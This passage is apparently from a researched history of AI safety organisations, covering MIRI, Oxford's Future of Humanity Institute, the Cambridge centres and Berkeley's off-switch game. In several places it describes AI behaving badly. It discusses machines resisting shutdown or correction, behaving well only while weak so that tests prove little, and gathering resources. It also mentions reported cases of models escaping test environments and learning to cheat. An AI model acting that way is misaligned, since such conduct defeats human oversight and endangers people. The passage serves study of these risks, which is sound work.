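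A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* advised against funding the institute. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent even if the institute designed a Friendly machine and 100 brilliant people checked the proof. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a system is secure, then discover an error in the proof or something their formal definition of security left out. They can repair the system afterwards, but the institute's plan depended on getting everything right before the first real test.

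Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both work out which action would score highest, but a tool only reports that action, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. If a superhuman machine could run as a tool, people could inspect its reasoning and even use the machine to help solve the problem of Friendliness.

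Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to write in English but very hard to program. The machine would still need to model the world, search for plans and explain them to a person. If the programmers scored it on the accuracy of its predictions, it might tell a patient that death was certain, and the patient's despair might make the prediction true. Some plans would also be too complicated for anyone to check. He added that much software, such as a car's stability control or a program that trades shares in microseconds, already acts without human approval because waiting for it is slow.

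Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right about what came next. The first widely used general-purpose AI systems were chatbots, which mostly answered questions, and nobody had written a utility function into them. But companies then gave them the means to act, largely for the reason Yudkowsky had given. Karnofsky had also considered that people might build dangerous agents in a race for power. He argued that the remedy in that case was to stop those people from launching the machines, since they were unlikely to hold off until someone had a theory of Friendliness.

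He also saw no particular evidence that the organisation's staff were suited to the task, and thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving more. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained, and he promised to work on both problems.

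### Mathematics for reasoning agents

From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematics. It held workshops for outside researchers. In 2014 Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who became the institute's director the next year, wrote most of a research agenda called "agent foundations". The agenda is about machines that choose actions to reach goals, and what it would mean for such a machine to reason well. The machine is part of the world it has to predict, and it may have to decide whether to trust a successor more intelligent than itself. It should also be "corrigible", which means that it lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goals give it a reason to resist.

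Another problem on the list concerned uncertainty about mathematics. A machine that inspects a program, perhaps its own replacement, may have to judge whether the program will ever do something harmful. Logic alone may determine the answer, but the machine lacks the time to work it out. Standard probability theory helps little, because it assumes an ideal reasoner that is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, the definition of pi determines all its digits, but 10 per cent seems a sensible probability that a digit too far along for anyone to compute is a 7.

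In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors explained how a machine could arrive at such probabilities. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. Each day the market sets new prices while a separate program gradually publishes proofs. The traders are also programs, and a trader is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

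A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Garrabrant and his co-authors count the prices as good reasoning if no efficient trader can exploit them.

This one condition requires a lot. Suppose that a statement costs 60 cents and its opposite costs 30 cents. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1. If those prices lasted forever, the trader could make unlimited profit. The two prices must therefore come to add up to $1, just as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1.

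Suppose that each day the market offers shares in a new statement that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, always at 30 cents. If about a tenth of these digits are sevens and no efficient program can find a pattern in them, a trader can sell the shares and pay out 10 cents on average, earning about 20 cents each time. It stakes only a small part of its money at once, so that a run of sevens can't ruin it. Its winnings grow without limit as the proofs come in. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could make money by buying instead. Prices for new digits therefore have to settle near 10 cents, and each price later moves to zero or $1 once a proof shows whether the digit is a 7.

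The paper also proves that a computer can run such a market. Its algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits what each can lose and combines them into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. A standard theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

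The result answers a question that people had worked on for decades. The same market can also set reasonable prices on statements about its own future prices. However, the guarantee applies only in the long run, so the market may give bad prices for a very long time first. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky now worked, reviewed the institute's research in 2016. Its advisers and outside reviewers thought that the institute had made limited progress on its agenda, and that even success would do little to reduce the risk compared with other research the foundation might support. The foundation still granted the institute $500,000, partly because it had recognised the problem early and drawn others to it. Soares welcomed the grant, and the institute kept to its agenda. *Logical Induction*, which the institute released within weeks, answered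 the criticism better than a rebuttal would have. In 2017 the foundation gave $3.75 million, citing a very favourable opinion of the paper from a leading machine-learning researcher. That opinion showed that the institute could do first-rate mathematics, but not whether the mathematics would make any real system safer.

### Secrecy, failure and a public alarm

By 2017 the institute's leaders had become more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive soon, and they added a new programme that relied more on engineering. In 2018 they decided to keep most new results private unless they had a specific reason to publish. They feared an insight into how minds work could help others build dangerous machines faster. They also thought researchers would feel freer to explore if they did not have to justify each idea to outsiders.

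Two years later, in December 2020, Soares announced that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. The statement did not cover all of the institute's mathematics, which continued on a smaller scale. The announcement was unusually frank for a charity addressing its donors. But the institute had kept the work secret, so other researchers had little chance to learn from the failure or judge whether the institute had given up too early.

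MIRI spent most of the next two years looking for a better plan and publishing its leaders' increasingly bleak views. The success of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, then started a public argument about AI. In early 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted a question at a White House briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). That year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their probability of doom.

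Bourgon's strategy update made policy and communications the main priorities. The institute had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the warnings more seriously than the institute expected. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further and now thought that humanity, at its present level of ability, should not attempt to align superhuman AI. This brought them close to Karnofsky's 2012 position that even the best team would probably get a Friendly machine wrong, and that the right response to reckless builders was to stop them.

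Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought the institute was best at research, and that experimental evidence would persuade government advisers and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would. A reader worried that if the institute based its whole case on the claim that alignment is extremely hard, and the companies then made progress that merely looked real, people might stop listening to it about anything else.

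The governance research has become quite specific. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compared four possible futures. In one, countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI work and agree to halt it. In the others, the United States seeks sole control of AI, governments regulate as lightly as they do now, or countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every case except the halt. That November, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a sample international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and restrict some kinds of research. Team member Rahman's summary says countries would have to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. That threshold is low, since Soares says that training a leading model takes tens or hundreds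 of thousands of advanced chips.

### The book and the years after

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Their argument starts from how companies make modern AI. Engineers train a system on huge numbers of problems instead of writing its goals, and they keep whatever tendencies help it succeed, which can include cheating and gathering resources. A system much more capable than people could destroy them without hating them. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame in 2026 that competition for the same resources would be enough, and that people would have no second chance to learn from the mistake.

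Public figures from the economist Ben Bernanke to Steve Bannon endorsed the book. MIRI (2025) acknowledges that some journalists called it essential while others dismissed it. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who once directed research at the institute, wrote against its "scary idea" in 2010 and later against the book. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, he suggests that a superintelligence might well develop compassionate values even if it started out nasty, though he admits that he has not quite convinced himself of this.

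The dispute is largely about whether today's systems are evidence about much stronger ones. Soares thinks that current AI is safe only because it would fail if it tried to destroy humanity, so its good behaviour now does little to reassure him. But he also treats recent incidents, in which models escaped from test environments and attacked real systems, as signs of what is coming. These views are consistent, because a weak system has little to gain by rebelling, and misbehaviour is evidence of danger even in a weak system. But together they mean that almost nothing a current model does could count strongly against his view. *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, in IBTimes UK, reports that in October 2026 he put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at over 50 per cent. That figure is a personal judgement, like the answers to Michie's poll half a century earlier.

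The institute's accounts show a shift from research toward outreach. Between 2024 and 2025, research spending fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million, while outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000. Book sales and royalties brought in $378,000, less than the book cost to produce and promote.

Money is no longer an immediate worry. At the end of 2025, the institute's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million from about 350 donors and a matching fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy, then gave $10 million. Another donor gave $2.9 million. The institute planned to spend around $8 million in 2026, and by May of that year MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people, including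 its leaders. Only a few of them still work on the technical problem.

Most of the others write, brief officials or study how a halt could work. In 2026 the institute started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs and privacy, in the hope of reaching people who would not read about extinction. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Bourgon testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025. As a charity, the institute can do only limited lobbying, so it works with groups that are freer to campaign.

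### The argument over its record

The best argument for the institute is that it worked on how to control superhuman AI when almost nobody else would. It was paying people to think about this more than 20 years before heads of AI companies signed a statement, in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was among the first to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014, and researchers working on modern systems still use the idea of corrigibility. Many of the people who later staffed other organisations came from LessWrong.

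Its research looks weaker by the institute's own standard, which was to solve the problem before the machines arrived. The 2014 agenda was meant to apply to any reasoning agent, but it best fits a machine whose designers understand its goals and methods. Companies instead trained enormous neural networks whose workings they only partly understand. Nobody has needed a logical inductor to build these systems or used one to make them safe. A defender can fairly answer that the theory was supposed to show what a trustworthy design would look like and that companies went ahead without one, but this also means that the work had little effect on what they built.

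The early attention may have done harm. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up general AI, partly by getting many of its builders interested in it. Altman was needling a critic and probably exaggerated. Still, the institute spent years persuading clever people that superhuman machines were possible and would matter more than anything else, and some of those people concluded they should build one.

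Donors who want clear results have reason to hesitate. When sceptics on the EA Forum questioned the institute's record during its 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI staff member replied that it wanted supporters who would let it try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying every one. This freedom allowed the institute to start early, but also to spend years working in secret on a programme that failed.

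The public campaign is easier to follow but hard to credit to any one group. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 lawmakers in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. Members of Congress have told the institute that the book influenced their thinking. But by then AI companies' employees were issuing similar warnings, and AI systems had become much more capable, which probably did more to alarm legislators than any book.

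## The Future of Humanity Institute and the university centres that followed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute could choose its own subjects and staff, but for years few academics took it seriously. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worried about many of the same dangers, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. Its staff could introduce themselves as Oxford researchers, which helped them get a hearing in parliaments and at the United Nations. But they had to follow the Faculty of Philosophy's rules on hiring and grants, and Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

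The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked there from 2006 until it closed and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) adds interviews with former staff, some of them critical. The chair of the faculty declined to comment to Ough, and the university sent him only a short general statement. The record therefore covers the institute's complaints in far more detail than the faculty's reasons.

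### A three-year project

James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. The institute said on its first website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It had three salaried researchers besides the director.

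Much of the institute's early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's memory and concentration. The European Union funded a project on this from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg says that the staff delivered what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions they cared about most. He also quotes a complaint that the lack of unrestricted donations forced the institute to chase academic grants and do less relevant work, which might put donors off. The pressure did make the group productive. Between November 2005 and July 2007, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books.

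Their main concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had explained why he gave it priority. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of that future, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Starting a century sooner would gain almost nothing by comparison, so anyone who wants the largest possible total of happy lives should put safety far ahead of speed. The argument works only for people who think that lives which may never begin count as much as present ones. It became a foundation of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Some scholars of AI ethics reject longtermism because they think it distracts from present harms.

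There are no statistics on human extinction, so the researchers had to work mostly with arguments, physics and probability theory. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined claims that some disaster is extremely unlikely. For example, physicists might calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand might contain a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is even one in a thousand when the calculation is wrong, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. According to Sandberg, this work showed that earlier safety analyses of accelerators were somewhat flawed.

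The institute also brought together people who had been working separately. In 2006 it helped start the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky published many of the Sequences. He spoke at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published a book of essays on the subject that year.

### Superintelligence

Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers. An early manuscript circulated at a conference in January 2011, where DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also spoke. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014.

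In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how fast Good's intelligence explosion would go. He defines the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Once a system does most of the work on itself, doubling its ability also doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same and the first doubling takes six months, so does every later one, and after five years the system is 1,024 times as capable. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's ability, it cancels out the extra effort. The system then gains the same amount every six months and is only 11 times as capable after five years. Bostrom leaned towards a fast transition, though the formula alone does not establish this and nobody could measure recalcitrance.

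A fast transition might put one project so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and its machine's goals would then matter enormously. Bostrom relied on two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky had already arrived at, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give a machine similar reasons to stay switched on, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources. His best-known example, from 2003, is a machine told to make paperclips that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A machine that understood its position would behave well while it was weak, so its good behaviour in tests would prove little. Soares's reasons for distrusting well-behaved models today closely follow this part of the book.

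Bostrom considered ways to limit what a machine can do, including confinement and tripwires, but thought they would help only temporarily at best. He put more hope in giving the machine the right goals, perhaps by having it work out what people would want on reflection, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004.

The orthogonality thesis, that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, is the easiest part of Bostrom's argument to defend, but it proves the least because it leaves open how likely developers are to build such a machine. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough that the forecast of one machine breaking out and taking over now looks outdated, because AI is developing as many systems. He thought it "a little harsh" to call the forecast a mistake, given how little AI existed when Bostrom made it.

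Eric Drexler, an engineer on Bostrom's staff, had raised a similar objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to get most of the benefits of AI from many separate services, each with a limited job, without needing a single agent with its own goals. This was a fuller version of Karnofsky's argument for tools. Several companies now have systems of similar strength, as Drexler's account suggests, but those systems also carry out long tasks on their own, which raises some of Bostrom's worries again.

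The book was a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Ough notes that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly, and the same concern applies to Yudkowsky's early work.

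### Experiments, surveys and races

Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety was a science, so the institute's staff submitted papers to those researchers' conferences. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied robots that learn from reward. If people often interrupt such a robot, it loses reward each time and may learn to avoid being interrupted. Armstrong and Orseau worked out what an algorithm needs to learn as if the interruptions had never happened. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property and showed how to adapt another method to have it.

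In a 2017 experiment called *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a program as it learned to play Atari games, and block any move that would lead to a "catastrophe". After about four hours, a second program that had learned to imitate the person took over the blocking. It prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, and the playing program found situations where the blocking program failed. The team also calculated that the method would need an impossible amount of human labour in harder environments.

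Owain Evans, who worked on that experiment, later helped create TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In the 2021 results, the best language model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse because they were better at reproducing human errors. Former staff also took ideas to companies. Jan Leike spent time at the institute before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.

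The institute's surveys had a less solid basis. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers at two major conferences in 2016 when machines would outperform people, and 352 replied. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years that machines would do every task better and more cheaply. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the forecast was about 120 years. The two events are nearly the same, so the wording alone moved the forecast by about 75 years. Sandberg accepts that the experts showed little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt their accuracy. The surveys are more useful as a record of what the field believed, and later rounds showed progressively shorter timelines. Michie's poll in the 1970s had the same weakness, but nobody repeated it to see how opinions changed.

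Some of the policy work was mathematical. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by skipping safety work, and whether disaster follows depends on the winner's level of safety. Adding teams makes the outcome worse. Giving teams more information can also make it worse, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to skip safety work. Openness about progress, which scientists usually welcome, could therefore raise the risk.

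Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg found another problem with independent decisions, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories each consider publishing something dangerous, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent, even if all five mean well. The remedy is for them to decide together or give some weight to the others' reluctance.

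### The money, and one large funder

The institute had modest funds for its first 11 years. According to Sandberg, 60 per cent came from the Oxford Martin School, which administered Martin's gift, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The amounts he lists add up to a little over £4 million. These shares total 100 per cent, so they must exclude research grants, such as €2 million from the European Research Council and $1.8 million that staff won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity.

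Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were in danger because they all relied on the same few computer models of catastrophes. If one of those models contained an error, many companies could lose money at once, much as banks had in 2008. Sandberg found the project useful but not a natural fit, and the institute passed the work on.

Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reports that £6 million came up front and that further funds were earmarked for recruiting staff. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided the money, lists a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity and the governance of AI as the grant's largest purposes. The institute grew to about 40 people, but the faculty then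 restricted hiring, which left a large part of the grant unspent.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff choose causes by how many lives they affect, how little money they already attract and how much additional money could achieve. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion, for causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare, and that it has supported AI safety since 2015.

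Few other donors would pay for AI safety then, so the field owes much of its size to this one couple and depends on their judgement. Open Philanthropy funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Oxford institute and the Berkeley centre described below. It also funds the magazine *Asterisk*, which disclosed this when it published Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a shorter version of the history. Researchers whose ideas Open Philanthropy's staff dislike have few other places to apply for funding, and those who want to criticise it have reason to hesitate.

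Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls a single dominant funder "a single point of failure". Its example is the FTX Foundation, which had promised large sums to the same causes before the cryptocurrency business of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022.

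The organisation has been looking for other donors, and it directed more than $100 million from them in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025. But funding from its main source, Good Ventures, is growing too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, the organisation's staff expected Good Ventures alone to provide around $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. More donors will add little independent judgement if they all take advice from the same organisation.

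### How the institute closed

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute grew larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Several staff members say that relations with the faculty worsened after its new chair arrived in 2018.

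The institute's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a successful project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered to pay. The university would have struggled to accept the money, partly because it was for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

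In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. Negotiations occasionally eased the freeze, but the institute steadily lost staff as their contracts expired. It had deliberately used contracts of two or three years so that it could take chances on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. Staff asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give them more autonomy, and they told Ough that this was poorly received.

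The institute's largest team left in 2021. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had started it in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle powerful AI, and his 2018 research agenda helped to define that field. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) corrected several popular beliefs about the country's abilities. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to share any extraordinarily large profits from AI. A company loses little by making such a promise while it still thinks those profits unlikely, but the promise is hard to enforce once the company has become immensely rich.

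The team became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent non-profit, to escape the faculty's restrictions. Dafoe soon moved to DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel took over. The centre can now hire whom it wants, and Sandberg counts it among the leading institutions in its field. It gave up Oxford's name and still relies on donors, including Open Philanthropy. Bostrom's institute discussed a similar move but stayed, mainly because its staff valued the connection with Oxford.

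By June 2022 the institute's headcount had returned to its 2017 level. On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a discussion list in 1996. He had heard that somebody was about to expose it. In the email he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked that sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message disgusting and rejected it completely. He also wrote that unequal education, nutrition and health care cause unfair differences in ability, and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to say whether there is any genetic contribution.

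That last remark drew much of the criticism, because some readers had expected him to reject the idea outright. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had found the old email, took it as evidence that longtermism grew out of eugenics. The Faculty Board said it rejected the views and the "abhorrent language", according to Cherwell, the student newspaper. The university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

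He returned to the institute not long before it closed. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned the following March that the institute would close, from an IT worker who came to ask for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson calls the decision difficult and thanks the researchers for an important contribution. Neither statement gives a reason. Bostrom says that the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted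 him. The dates partly support this, since the freeze came more than two years before the email became public. But the scandal is unlikely to have helped the institute, which it left without a director for seven months when it badly needed allies.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement, and Sandberg writes that bureaucracy gradually suffocated it. He also admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics, badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive some of its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one.

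Former colleagues are more critical of how Bostrom and the institute dealt with the university. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant, but it reached the faculty, and he says it set the institute back by about a year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an earlier administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh arranged to meet him monthly, and they found a way to do nearly everything the institute wanted.

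This is good evidence that some of the conflict was avoidable, at least in the early years. Another good piece of evidence is that the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty but published more conventional papers, outlasted Bostrom's group. The faculty evidently tolerated the subject. Still, a ban on recruitment is a severe response to bad manners, and nobody outside Oxford can judge whether it was fair without a fuller explanation from the university.

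Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's work was of low quality and perhaps harmful, because it treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately and neglected the institutions and incentives that produce them all. The institute usually replied that a small group can do little about such large causes. Cremer also thinks Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment.

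In 2019 the staff had already listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document, which remained private. Many of them named trouble with the administration, and many also named the risk that too much of their research would stay in private documents.

### The Cambridge centres

In 2011 Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who said he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The following year they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Tallinn provided the first funding, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation later paid for a large project on extreme technological risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director while still helping to run the Oxford institute. He shared control with a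 board of senior professors, so he had less freedom than Bostrom, but the centre depended less on one person.

Its research covers more than AI. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), by Shahar Avin and colleagues, partly answers Cremer's objection. It sorts disasters by which vital system they damage, how the damage spreads and why people fail to prevent it. A huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have very different causes, but both could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, so the same food reserves would help after either. The scheme is less helpful for a machine that works against people's defences, because the machine, unlike an eruption, could adapt to them.

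The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Price was its first academic director and Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, its executive director. It had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. From the start it studied issues raised by present uses of AI, including bias and trust, as well as by uses in the distant future.

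One of its projects borrowed tests from animal psychology. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents in a simulated arena where the player has to find food. Both groups could steer well enough. The children did much better than the agents when they had to take a detour or remember that food still existed after it rolled out of sight, and both groups did badly at using tools. The agents dated from a 2019 competition, so their scores don't show what AI can do now. The method is still useful because it can show which ability a system lacks, which a single overall score cannot.

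Cambridge moved both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023. They now work alongside researchers who study the same subjects, whereas the Oxford institute reported to a faculty that mostly taught philosophy. However, the Leverhulme grant was due to end in 2026, and few funders commit money for ten years.

### Berkeley and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million to start. Russell's colleagues were mostly computer scientists working in their own discipline, so they had less need to explain their work to their university than Bostrom's group of philosophers, engineers and neuroscientists did.

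Russell thinks the usual way of building AI is mistaken, because designers give a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues even where they described it badly. He wants machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell released in 2016, shows how such uncertainty could give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

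In a hypothetical example, a household robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. It believes there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case she would gain 40 points, and a 40 per cent chance that she needs them, in which case she would lose 50. The robot can throw them out immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch.

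If the robot acts at once, it earns 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50, or 4 points on average. If it switches itself off, it earns nothing. If it waits, its owner lets it continue when she wants the papers gone and stops it when she doesn't, so it earns 0.6 × 40, or 24 points on average. Disabling the switch would therefore lose the robot an average of 20 points. It has no desire to obey and no rule against resisting, but it leaves the switch alone because its owner knows whether she wants the papers gone and it doesn't.

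The result depends on how sure the robot is and how reliable its owner is. If the robot is certain that she wants the papers gone, acting and waiting are both worth 40 points, so it has no reason to prefer waiting. If she presses the wrong button 20 per cent of the time, waiting is still worth 15.2 points at the original odds, and the robot waits. But if it is also 95 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 35.5 points and waiting only 29.9, so it goes ahead without her.

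A confident robot is dangerous mainly when it is mistaken. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which the programmers wrongly describe what people might want. The robot then misreads the order to shut down, or learns nothing from it, and loses its reason to comply. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a corrigible machine. Nobody had found a satisfactory design for one, but the Berkeley game at least shows exactly which assumptions a machine needs to cooperate.

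Companies have adopted only part of Russell's idea. When they train language models on human ratings, they usually fit a single formula to the ratings and then train the model to score well on it. The model learns about people's preferences this way, but it does not explicitly represent uncertainty about whether the formula is right. In the off-switch game, that uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Open Philanthropy renewed the centre's funding in 2021 with about $11.4 million over five years.

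## Panels convened by AI researchers, from 2008

Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to AI from outside the field, and for years most AI researchers took little notice of them. In 2008 the researchers' own professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel to consider some of the same worries. The organisers saw a precedent in a 1975 conference at which biologists set limits on their own experiments.

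### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to refrain from the riskiest experiments until a conference could discuss them, and as far as anyone knows, every scientist complied.

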